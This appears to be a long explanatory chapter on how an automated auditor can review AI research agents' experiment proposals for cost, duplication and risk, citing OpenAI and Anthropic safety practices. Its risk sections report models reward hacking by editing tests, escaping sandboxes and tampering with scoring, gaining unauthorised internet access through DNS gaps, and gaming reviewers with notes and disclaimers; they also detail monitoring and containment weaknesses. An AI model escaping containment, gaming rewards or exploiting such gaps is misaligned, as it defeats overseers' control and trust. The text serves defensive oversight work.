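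Time estimates can be biased the other way. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated the duration of their own tasks four- to sevenfold, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, made better forecasts for longer tasks. An auditor therefore can't apply one safety margin to all of an agent's figures. It needs records of what similar work used.

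### How agents spend a budget

An agent may request a sensible budget and still spend it poorly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about controlling the personality traits of language models and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data becomes unreliable on new data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in language model credit, and additional credit for GPUs. It could check its remaining time and money at any point. The original authors helped set the budgets and later reviewed the agents' papers.

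Both papers were rejected. Their experiments were too small to support their conclusions and relied heavily on hand-picked or synthetic data, yet both agents had left more than half of their language-model credit unspent. The agent working on personality traits used just over a third of its credit. It had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again.

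When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent made the opposite mistake and used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the credit trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up its best candidate.

The study covered only two questions with a handful of runs, so it can't show how common either pattern is. Kirgis and colleagues also doubt that more resources would have made the papers acceptable, because the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data. Still, the auditor should question requests that look too small as well as those that look too large. It should also ask how much of the budget the proposer will reserve for the main experiment during exploration.

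### Judging a cost and enforcing a limit

Deciding whether 1,250 GPU-hours is reasonable for comparing three loss functions takes judgement. A smaller model might answer the question just as well, or the third loss function might add little. An auditor can consider such alternatives in a way that a fixed rule can't. Once the auditor has approved a figure, the harness should enforce it, since that takes only subtraction. In agents4science's *Governed Tool Use Agent*, a small teaching example, an agent that has spent $92 of a $100 budget requests a $10 simulation, and the program rejects the request.

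*Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes Scientist World, a much larger system built on this principle. Its agents turned 1,000 published papers into working experiments that other agents can try to improve on. The agents submitted about 240,000 computing jobs, and no person reviewed any of the papers. Nexus, a layer of software between the agents and the processors, controls the compute budget. An agent must file a request in a fixed format rather than launch a job itself, and Nexus admits the job only if it fits three limits.

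The table shows how a group might set such limits for the loss-function experiment after the pilot run, when the estimate is 111 GPU-hours per run and 1,670 in total.

| Limit | What it prevents | Possible setting |
|---|---|---|
| Per job | A stuck job that keeps running | 130 GPU-hours |
| Use at one time | One project taking over the cluster | 24 processors |
| Remaining balance | Many small jobs that add up | 1,800 GPU-hours at the start |

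The per-job limit needs some headroom so that the harness doesn't kill a sound run just before it finishes. The balance has to account for jobs that are still running. Otherwise, two 60-GPU-hour jobs could both start when only 100 GPU-hours are left.

Nexus does not assess whether a job is worth running, and the figures from Scientist World show why someone should. Each paper could use up to 70 GPU-hours, but the median paper used 0.4, partly because Lu and colleagues had favoured papers that took little compute to reproduce. A pointless 20 GPU-hour job would have left most papers' balances well above zero.

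The balance can also understate what a project uses. If a machine fails, Scientist World restarts the job on another one and doesn't charge the project for the lost work. This is fair to the agent, which did nothing wrong, but the group has still used the processor time and needs to include it in its planning.

### When the agent does not answer

Nexus also reviews long jobs while they run. At set intervals it saves the latest logs and wakes the responsible agent, which can let the job continue, cancel it or change its approach. Many broken experiments show early signs, such as a wrong data path or a rising training error, so a review can save most of the compute. If the agent doesn't reply in time, the job continues, because Lu and colleagues didn't want a missing reply to hold up the computing.

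The alternative is to stop the job. Suppose that a job whose agent has gone silent is broken with probability *p*, has done *S* GPU-hours of work since its last checkpoint, and needs *R* more to finish. If it continues, it wastes *pR* GPU-hours on average. If the harness stops it, the average waste is (1 − *p*)*S*, because a sound job has to repeat the lost work. Continuing is cheaper when

*p* < *S* ÷ (*S* + *R*)

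For a job without checkpoints, the right-hand side is the fraction already complete. If an 83-GPU-hour run has used ten GPU-hours, continuing is expected to use less compute than stopping when the chance of a fault is below 12 per cent. After 70 GPU-hours, the threshold is 84 per cent. But if the run saved a checkpoint one GPU-hour before the ten-hour mark, the threshold at that mark falls to just over 1 per cent, and stopping is probably the better choice.

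The default in Nexus therefore suits Scientist World, where most jobs are small and an interrupted job starts again from the beginning. But the harness can pause a long training run with regular checkpoints without losing much work, and another experiment can use the processors in the meantime. If the harness paused jobs after any missed review, however, an outage at the company that supplies the language model would stop every agent from replying and halt every job on the cluster. To allow for this, a harness could let a job continue after one missed review and pause it after the second only if other agents are still replying.

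A model's estimate of the budget it needs can also be too optimistic. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five language models working on puzzles, web searches, software repairs and warehouse planning. They then replayed each attempt and asked the model at every step how much more budget it would need, or whether the task had become impossible. On attempts that ended in failure, the models still rated success as possible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Stopping each attempt as soon as the model rated the task impossible saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens on failed attempts, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

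None of these tasks was a training run, but an agent that reviews its own experiment may well be just as optimistic. A group could also send the logs to the auditor, since the auditor didn't design the run.

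## Checking for overlap with other experiments

An experiment is a waste if the group already has the answer, even when its compute estimate is correct. The auditor therefore searches the experiment registry for work on the same question. Deciding what counts as the same experiment is the hard part, because two agents can write different code to test one idea, or almost identical code to test two different ideas.

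### Three levels of matching

The strictest test is whether the proposed configuration is identical to another experiment's. The harness hashes the code, data and settings and looks up the hash in the registry, which takes almost no time. But any edit changes the hash, even a reworded comment. The harness can avoid some of these false differences by ignoring job names and output folders. It should also store the seed separately, or a repeat with a new seed will look like a new experiment.

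A looser test compares descriptions. A language model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator removes the effect of the lists' overall size. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1. The registry reports every earlier experiment that scores above a chosen threshold.

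The most demanding test is whether the two experiments have an equivalent effect. The auditor reads both code changes, works out what each does to the model, and checks whether any remaining difference could change the result.

Suppose the loss-function proposal doubles the weight on hard words. The table compares it with five experiments that might already be in the registry, using invented similarity scores.

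| Earlier experiment | Hash | Similarity | Same experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical files and settings | Same | 1.00 | Yes |
| Same experiment with a reworded comment in the code | Different | 0.99 | Yes |
| "Discount predictable text": halves the weight on easy words | Different | 0.78 | Yes |
| Doubles the weight on rare words | Different | 0.93 | No |
| Same loss on a model with 3 billion parameters | Different | 0.96 | No |

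The hash finds only the identical files. Comparing descriptions also finds the version with the reworded comment, but it gives a low similarity score to the experiment that puts less weight on predictable text. If the code takes a weighted average, only the ratio between the weights matters, so doubling the weight on hard words produces exactly the same loss as halving the weight on easy ones. An auditor could see this in the code, or run both versions on one batch of text and check that the losses match.

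A threshold of 0.75 would catch all three repeats, but it would also block the tests on rare words and on the larger model. Raising it to 0.95 would let the discounted version through and still block the larger model. No threshold sorts this table correctly, because changing one number in a description can make it a new experiment, and a completely reworded description may still describe the same one. Similarity is more useful for choosing which earlier experiments the auditor should read closely.

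### How a threshold behaved in practice

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou et al., 2026) describes a shared repository where research agents publish results, hypotheses and failures for other agents to build on. The repository uses Git, the standard software for tracking versions of code. For nearly 12 days, 13 agents used it to work on one problem, setting the parameters of a new language model from existing models without training it. They published 1,703 contributions and reduced the model's error from 3.39 to 1.899 bits per byte.

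Agora groups contributions whose descriptions have a similarity of at least 0.90. The agents had written exact scores into their descriptions, which kept nearly identical experiments in separate groups, so Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80. The largest group then held more than a third of all activity, compared with about 8 per cent at 0.90. The grouping rule probably contributed to this increase, because a contribution joins a group if it is close to any one member, so a chain of small variations can connect experiments that have little in common.

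Agora used the groups to point agents towards neglected ideas, and didn't block anything. Blocking would probably have done harm, because the best method was built through a long series of contributions that each changed one thing. But most of the variants achieved very little. The first 18 scored contributions produced about 98 per cent of the total improvement, and the other 1,106 produced the rest.

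Partway through the run, Zhang and colleagues added summaries of the groups and told eight of the agents to look beyond the crowded group. Less than three hours after those agents restarted, one of them set a new best score by changing a part of the model that few experiments had explored. But the agents received the summaries and the new instructions together, so it is unclear which helped.

### A combination that repeated its source

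In AgentX-Model, the Auditor found a duplicate that was visible only in the code. The proposal was a Composition of two earlier experiments, here called A and B. The Assembler treated an output projection as something B had introduced, and proposed adding it to A. An output projection is a set of learned weights that mixes the results of an attention layer before passing them on.

The Auditor read both parents' code changes and found that A already had the projection, so the proposed combination would have repeated A. It also left out B's distinct contribution, a normalisation step that rescales one of the model's internal representations. The draft had passed the automated checks. Comparing descriptions probably wouldn't have exposed the mistake either, because the draft described the projection as new to A.

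The Assembler rewrote the question to ask whether B's normalisation would improve A, given that the normalisation had not raised AUC in B. The Auditor then found that the new draft put the normalisation before the wrong component and checked only that the step was active, not whether it improved AUC. The Assembler corrected both faults. The two blocking reviews and two resubmissions took about 27 minutes from the first request for review to delivery.

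Without the review, the group might have trained A a second time. Since repeated runs of one implementation vary by about 0.002 in AUC, the duplicate could have looked like a small improvement. To avoid such repeats, Yang and colleagues have the Research Agent compare each parent's complete changes with the common baseline. The agent keeps one copy of each shared change and chooses between conflicting ones. If one parent then has nothing to add, there is no combination to test.

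### An answer filed under another question

A group may also already have the answer to a question it has never asked. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026, Journal of the Royal Society Interface) describes an example from a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The paper's system generates hypotheses about baker's yeast and tests them with laboratory robots. One hypothesis was that yeast containing more proline, an amino acid, would be less resistant to formic acid.

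Before running the experiment, the researchers queried their database and found that the laboratory had already given yeast both proline and formic acid. The earlier experiment tested whether a different substance, aminoadipate, might protect yeast from the acid. It used proline as a negative control, a comparison to show whether any effect was specific to aminoadipate. The yeast's resistance had not dropped with proline, which contradicted the new hypothesis, so the laboratory could give that hypothesis a lower priority.

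The search worked because the database records the conditions of each experiment as well as its purpose. It stores each hypothesis as an intervention and an expected observation, and uses fixed vocabularies for substances and traits. A query for proline and formic acid therefore finds the data even if the experiment was about something else. Controls from machine-learning experiments could be useful in the same way. For example, another agent could use the standard-loss runs in the loss-function experiment to estimate how much the unmodified model's accuracy varies between seeds, if the registry lists those runs separately.

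Brunnsåker and colleagues demonstrate this reuse on only one simple hypothesis. In their tests, language models sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong when a hypothesis combined several conditions, and an auditor could easily miss an experiment recorded with that error. A fixed vocabulary is also harder to maintain in machine learning, where a new loss function has no standard name.

### What the registry has to record

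RSI-Master, a system whose agents improve language models through further training, keeps much of the information an auditor would need. Du, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Master*, represent each experiment as

*z* = (*θ*ᵢₙ, *a*, *θ*ₒᵤₜ, *e*)

where *θ*ᵢₙ is the starting model, *a* is the action taken, including its data and settings, *θ*ₒᵤₜ is the resulting model, and *e* is the evidence, such as test results and reviews. Links connect each experiment to the ones whose models it continued, and together they form an experiment graph. Agents can add to the graph but can't delete anything. Each record also names the agent responsible and shows whether the experiment was accepted or flagged for breaking the rules. A flagged experiment shouldn't prevent another agent from doing the same test properly.

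Agora also records untested hypotheses and failures. Its agents labelled 60 contributions as negative or null results, and later agents cited such records when choosing what to try. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) adds to such records where in the model a change acts and the conditions under which the result holds. The location matters because putting the same normalisation step before a different component is a different experiment.

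The registry should also keep every round of an experiment. Zhuang and colleagues had an agent adapt 30 published methods to one recommendation model, and for 22 of them, the last valid round scored lower than an earlier one. If the registry kept only the final version, another agent might spend compute rediscovering the better result.

| Record | What the auditor can find with it |
|---|---|
| Code version, data hash, settings and seeds | Exact repeats, and repeats with a new seed |
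| The change and where in the model it acts | Equivalent changes under another name |
| Every arm and control | Answers filed under another question |
| Each round's results, including failures | Tests that a later version has overwritten |
| Whether the run was valid | Matches that don't answer the question |
| Status, owner and expiry time | Work still in progress |

These records help only if the search covers them. Agora's searchable index omitted 45 contributions that were still in its Git history, including 24 failed first attempts that the same agents soon reposted. For part of the run, a fault also meant that the service for retrieving the contribution graph returned at most 200 entries. An auditor relying on that service could have judged an idea new because its record was missing, so a search should report how many records it covered.

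It is hard to say how much compute such a registry saves. When Du and colleagues removed RSI-Master's experiment-management software, the average score of the models it produced fell from 54.49 to 46.69 across seven tests. But the software also controls how the agents train and evaluate models, so we can't tell from the drop how many repeats the records prevented.

### Two proposals at the same moment

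Auditors can miss duplicate experiments that are proposed at the same time, even with a complete record of past experiments. If two agents submit the weighted loss at 10:00 and separate auditors search the registry at 10:05, neither finds a match and both approve. The gap would be much longer if the registry listed only finished experiments. The loss-function experiment uses 1,670 GPU-hours, or almost three days on 24 GPUs, and until it ended, an auditor checking the same idea from another agent would find no match.

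Approving a proposal therefore has to reserve its question in the registry. This is easy for identical configurations, because a database can refuse a second reservation with the same hash. Comparing descriptions and code takes longer, so two auditors reviewing overlapping proposals could both finish before either had made a reservation. To prevent this, the harness can enter every proposal in the registry before its review begins. The auditor of the later proposal will then find the earlier one, and the harness holds the later proposal until the earlier one has a verdict. If the earlier proposal is approved, its entry becomes a reservation. If it is rejected, the harness releases the later one.

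A reservation also needs an expiry date, which the agent can extend while its job is running. Otherwise an agent that crashed would block the question indefinitely. The reservation should cover a particular change in a particular setting, such as the weighted loss on the 1-billion-parameter model. An agent that reserved "loss functions" in general would block every variant that the auditor had deliberately allowed.

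Agora lets agents tag a contribution as work in progress to reduce duplication. The tag doesn't stop other agents from doing the same work, because agents still choose their own experiments. Eight of the agents could also check for overlap unofficially, since they shared a machine and could see one another's running programs. Several reported choosing an experiment after seeing what the others were running. RSI-Master instead has a main agent that assigns the research tasks, and some configurations let agents register a proposed change before testing it. Registering a change could reserve it for that agent if the harness stopped others from testing it.

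Zhang and colleagues found 523 pairs of Agora contributions in which different accounts posted identical scores, 76 per cent of them within an hour of each other. After they removed verifications and pairs in which one contribution built on the other, 499 pairs remained, with much the same timing. These counts don't measure how often agents duplicated work, because different methods can produce the same score and two agents may have rerun the same earlier code. Measuring duplication would require comparing the methods behind each pair.

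### Repeating an experiment on purpose

Some experiments are worth repeating. A group may want to confirm a surprising result before building on it, check that it holds on different hardware or data, or measure chance variation between runs. An accidental duplicate could provide the same measurements, but its proposer expects a new finding and may report the result as independent support without realising that it only repeats earlier work.

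Agora treats a deliberate repeat as a separate type of contribution, called a verification. It must name exactly one target, and agents can't verify their own work. A confirmed verification adds 20 points to the target's evidence score and a failed one subtracts 20, while an ordinary follow-up by another agent adds 5. If the same agent verifies a target several times, only its latest verdict counts.

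The agents posted 165 verifications of 95 targets, and none reported a failure. This evidence is limited because any attempts that weren't posted would have left no record. Identical code also gave exactly the same score on the same type of hardware, so rerunning it there could expose a false or incomplete report but couldn't show whether the method worked more generally. Most repeats on different hardware agreed to within 0.0005 bits per byte. However, the agents had selected every part of the method on the same 200 texts, and none of these reruns could test whether the results would hold on new texts.

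A proposal for a repeat should therefore identify the earlier experiment and the specific result in doubt, and explain what decision depends on that result. It should list what will stay the same and what will change, and state how close the new result must be to the original to count as confirmation. For the weighted loss, an agent might write that the group plans to use it on a much larger model, that the original three runs all used one dataset, and that three runs on a second dataset will show whether the gain carries over. The auditor can then check whether anyone has already done that repeat, which it couldn't do if the only reason given were "to make sure".

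### Judging whether an idea is new

The registry covers only the group's own work, so an auditor may also have to compare a proposal with published research. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark that tests how well language models do this. It contains 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. The model receives a summary of each idea, along with the titles and abstracts of an average of about 25 related works. It then rates the idea from 1 (every part already exists) to 5 (highly innovative) and justifies its rating.

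Schopf and Färber derived the correct ratings from the conference reviewers' scores, and kept only papers on which the reviewers closely agreed. The models' reasoning closely resembled the reviewers', but even leading models gave significantly different ratings. A group therefore shouldn't trust an auditor's verdict on novelty just because the explanation sounds like an expert's.

The benchmark tests duplicate detection only indirectly. Only 75 of its ideas have the lowest rating, and reviewers scored novelty together with significance. The model is also given related works from the papers' own citations, whereas an auditor has to find them and may miss the most important one.

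A high novelty rating doesn't make an experiment worth running either. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) summarises a blind study by Si and colleagues, in which more than 100 researchers in language processing rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than experts' ideas but less feasible. In a follow-up study, the AI-generated ideas scored significantly lower than the human ones once people had carried them out. Comparing each idea only with the literature also won't show that ten agents have just proposed the same one. If an auditor names the closest earlier experiment and states exactly what the new one would change, a person can open both and check whether the difference is real.

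## Checking risks and their mitigations

An experiment can be new and fit the compute budget but still be dangerous to run. The weighted-loss experiment carries very little risk because it reads ordinary text, writes to one folder and produces a small model much like many others. Suppose the agent next proposes to train the same 1-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on programming exercises. The model will write thousands of programs, and the cluster will run them before anyone has read them. If one of them deletes a shared dataset or contacts an outside computer, wrongly approving the proposal does the group much more harm than wasting GPU-hours would.

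### Five kinds of hazard

The table lists the main hazards apart from cost, with mitigations a proposal could include and the evidence an auditor should ask for. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, and credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give access to other systems.

| Hazard | Mitigation to name | Evidence that it is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Network access and credentials | A sandbox that blocks outside connections, and temporary keys that open only what the job needs | The submitted job's settings, a failed connection attempt from inside the sandbox, and a list of the keys the job can read |
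| Sensitive data | A named dataset without personal details, in a restricted folder | The dataset's hash, a scan for personal details, and the permissions of the job's account |
| Training that may teach harmful behaviour | Tested tasks and scoring rules, monitoring, and frequent checkpoints | A review record for the exact version of each task, and a checkpoint that loads correctly |
| Dangerous capabilities in the resulting model | Tests during training, a score that stops the run, and restricted storage for the model | The starting model's scores, the stopping rule in the harness, and the folder's access list |
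| Physical or biological procedures | Limits built into the equipment, and a qualified person's approval | A test of the limits, and an approval that names the exact version of the procedure |

Proposers easily overlook credentials because a job often inherits them. If the programming experiment runs under a researcher's own account, the model's programs can open whatever the researcher can, including folders unrelated to the experiment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Under these practices, the sandbox may connect only to the model's own API (the interface programs use to reach the model), and the API keys stay outside the sandbox.

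Sensitive data still poses a risk after the run because a language model can memorise passages from its training text and repeat them later. A model trained on medical records therefore needs the same access limits as the records. Deleting the dataset afterwards, which a proposer may offer to do, doesn't remove what the model has learned.

Training can also unintentionally teach a model to misbehave. Reinforcement learning uses environments, each with tasks, tools and a scoring rule. If a programming exercise awards points whenever the tests pass, the model may learn to edit the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task.

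To examine how far such habits can spread, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulated scenarios, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it would also tamper with its own scoring. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of the company's public models. The researchers chose all 80 environments for their flaws, so the result doesn't show how much harm one bad environment does among many good ones. Still, it gives the auditor a reason to treat a careless scoring rule as a hazard as well as a flaw in the method. As a sensible mitigation, the study used another language model to simulate the result of every action, so the attacks had no real target.

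OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in one of them needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Critical level matters more to an auditor because a model could reach it partway through the run. The proposal should therefore state how often the run will repeat the capability tests and at what score the harness will stop it.

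An auditor can check the planned settings of a physical experiment against fixed limits, as the safety agent in the quantum laboratory did with voltage and power. A biological procedure is harder to reduce to a few limits. At the Chalmers yeast laboratory, people checked the plans for safety.

### Stated and verified mitigations

A proposer can describe the right safeguard in good faith and still submit a job that lacks it, because they are describing how the environment ought to work, while the job follows its actual settings, including defaults that nobody has looked at for months. A mitigation is stated if the proposal describes it, and verified once the auditor has confirmed it from a setting, file or test result on the system that will run the job.

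In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a test environment that should have had no internet connection. The earliest went undetected for roughly three months, according to a congressional letter from Rep. Casar's office.

A safeguard can also work well but fail to cover one route into the system. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes classifiers, which are automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. An auditor who asked only whether the company had such filters would have missed this gap.

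A company's policy doesn't show that a particular run complies with it, either. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before its answer, because doing so could teach the model to hide its actual reasoning. But Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and traced the error to several misconfigurations.

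### Checking a claim of "no internet access"

In the programming experiment, the proposer writes that the model's programs will run "in a sandbox with no internet access". The auditor gets the job's final settings from the harness, after the cluster has filled in every default, because a copy from the proposer could be out of date. The job uses one sandbox for training and another for evaluation.

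| Setting | Value | Does it fit the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing connections from the training sandbox | Blocked | Yes |
| Exceptions to the block | The group's software-package server | Only if that server can't fetch new files from the internet on request |
| Name lookups (DNS) | Cluster default | Unclear, because lookups may leave the cluster |
| Outgoing connections from the evaluation sandbox | Not set, so the cluster default applies, which allows them | No |
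| Credentials | The researcher's personal key | The claim doesn't mention them, but the key is a hazard of its own |

The evaluation sandbox is open to the internet. The proposer probably blocked connections in the training file and never looked at the evaluation file. The auditor returns the proposal and asks the proposer to block connections in both sandboxes, replace the personal key with a temporary one, and answer the questions about the package server and the lookups.

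DNS, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses, is easy to forget because a lookup hardly seems like a connection. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of an OpenAI safety statement by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a gap in the DNS settings on 20 September 2026. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

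The auditor may also misread the settings, or the cluster may fail to apply them. So once the proposer has corrected the files, the harness starts both sandboxes without the model and runs a short program in each. The program tries to reach an outside address, which should fail, and a server the job is allowed to use, which should succeed. Without the second attempt, a program that crashed immediately would give the same result as a sealed sandbox. The harness stores the results with a hash of the settings and blocks the launch if the settings change.

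This test finds an open connection but not a flaw that takes skill to exploit. Anthropic recommends that outside evaluators have the model probe the sandbox before an evaluation, offline and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models that continuously try to reach the internet from its training systems. That much effort probably isn't justified for a model with 1 billion parameters, but the auditor should ask for this kind of probing when the model in training is capable enough to find such flaws itself.

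The auditor should also read what the proposer plans to tell the model about its environment. Anthropic advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox turns out to have internet access, the first wording still applies, but the second would be false and might lead the model to conclude that the outside systems it can see aren't real.

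### Whether the safeguard acts in time

A verified safeguard can still act too late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes multi-stage monitoring in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. After a highest-priority alert, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

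If a proposal names "monitoring" as its mitigation, the auditor has to find out what kind of monitoring it means and whether it would act quickly enough to prevent the harm. Monitoring that responds within an hour may be fast enough to stop a model from picking up a bad habit over several days of training, but a program can copy a dataset in seconds. For attempts to escape a test environment, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

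The compute budget should also include monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If the programming experiment uses 500 GPU-hours to generate the model's answers, similar monitoring would add about 100 GPU-hours.

### Three tiers of approval

A group can keep most proposals out of the queue for human attention by sorting them into tiers according to risk.

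| Tier | Who decides on the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic | The harness, by fixed rules | The weighted loss on ordinary text, in a standard sandbox that has passed its connection test |
| 2. Auditor approval | The auditor, after checking the settings | Reinforcement learning on programming exercises with a small model and no outside connections |
| 3. Human sign-off | A named person, who receives the auditor's findings | The same training with internet access or a frontier model, or any biological procedure |

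The tiers apply only to risk. The auditor still checks a Tier 1 proposal for cost, overlap and soundness.

The harness should assign the tier from facts it can read, such as the starting model, the datasets, the tools and the network settings. If proposers chose their own tier, they could avoid a review by describing the experiment as routine. The most serious hazard determines the tier, because a well-protected dataset doesn't make an open network safer.

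A proposal should move to a higher tier if the auditor can't verify one of its mitigations. For example, if the cluster doesn't report where its DNS lookups go, the programming experiment needs a person's approval until somebody finds out. A proposal should also move up if it could cause harm that reaches people outside the group or that nobody could undo, such as a leak of personal data. Such a proposal belongs in Tier 3 even when its safeguards have passed every test, since the tests may have missed something.

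An experiment can also move to a higher tier solely because it uses a more capable model. OpenAI applies its strictest security to any work that involves its Astra models or cybersecurity. It requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools when the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model is used with tools.

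A proposal should also inherit the tier of the experiment that produced its starting model, which the harness can look up in the registry. Suppose an agent wants to fine-tune the model that Anthropic trained on 80 flawed environments, using harmless text about cooking. The data and code would look like Tier 1, but the starting model has a known tendency to attack other systems. The registry lookup also helps when an agent splits a risky project into harmless-looking steps, for example by collecting personal data in one proposal and training on it in the next.

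A proposal can also qualify for less review. If a group tests one standard sandbox thoroughly and locks its settings, hundreds of ordinary experiments can use it without a new risk review. This probably saves more time than a faster auditor would. The group should repeat the tests whenever someone changes the sandbox or the cluster it runs on.

### OpenAI's documentation for frontier runs

At OpenAI, people approve the largest training runs. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match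 the rigor of aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation covers training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that both AI agents and people would check the training data. OpenAI also recommends storing records of the agents' activity in a form nobody can alter, so that investigators could reconstruct an incident even if an agent had tried to hide what it did.

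*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes an approval procedure in which another member of the team writes a dissent report once the safety case is complete. That person looks for weaknesses in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the training team has to respond to the report. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to verify the claims in the safety case.

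A smaller group could adopt the dissent report by having a second agent argue against an approval before the harness accepts it. This would use little compute compared with a long training run. The second agent should run on a different language model from the auditor.

OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. Nexus instead continues by default when a message goes unanswered, but in Scientist World this puts only GPU-hours at risk, whereas an unanswered safety alert may mean that a model is harming somebody outside the experiment.

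The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model, and 卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting them into practice. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi broadly welcomes the guidelines but worries that they rely on listing risks, and doubts that they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. The same objection applies to the five hazards above, so an auditor needs permission to escalate a proposal that seems dangerous for a reason not on the list.

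By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also considered training frontier models responsible only if they had no live internet access. OpenAI uses agents to inspect training data and monitors to track runs, but it doesn't describe an automated reviewer that reads and approves proposed experiments.

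### Anthropic's review of training environments

Anthropic has a system closer to an automated auditor, although it reviews training environments, not experiment proposals. By spring 2026, Anthropic was automatically reviewing every reinforcement learning environment before and during training. However, the company was producing environments faster than the system could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one it flagged.

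In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before entering another training run. During the freeze, the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings.

After the July disclosure, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for its unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. By 31 August, most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments remained on hold pending human review, and others pending a better classifier. In effect, automated checks cleared most of the work and people decided on part of the rest, much as in a tiered scheme.

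Reviewing each environment separately can't catch everything a model learns from the whole set. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that never mentioned one. It had picked up the habit in environments whose instructions did mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. An auditor might have approved each of those environments, so the checkpoints were a more useful safeguard than a stricter review would have been.

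### Measuring how many hazards an auditor misses

The 10 per cent figure includes only the problems Anthropic found, and the company acknowledges that its detection missed some flawed environments. In other cases, monitors correctly flagged an environment, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in training longer than it should have. Anthropic doesn't report how often either error occurred.

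Reviewers can easily get into the habit of dismissing flags when real hazards are rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 proposals contain a serious hazard, and that an auditor flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the safe ones, raising 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. A person who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right in about 84 per cent of cases and would let all 18 flagged hazards through.

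Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An auditor can help by quoting the setting that caused the objection. For example, a reviewer can confirm in a minute that the evaluation sandbox allows outgoing connections, but can't check a vague warning about "possible network risk".

A group can measure how many hazards its auditor misses by taking proposals that people have already judged safe, making a copy of each with one hazard added, and submitting both versions. In half of the copies, the hazard should appear in the text, such as a plan to download new data during training. In the other half, the hazard should be a change to the job's settings, with the text left the same. The group should score the two halves separately, because an auditor may be good at recognising a dangerous plan but poor at noticing when the settings contradict a reassuring sentence.

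The test needs a lot of cases. If an auditor catches all of *n* planted hazards, the highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

maximum miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

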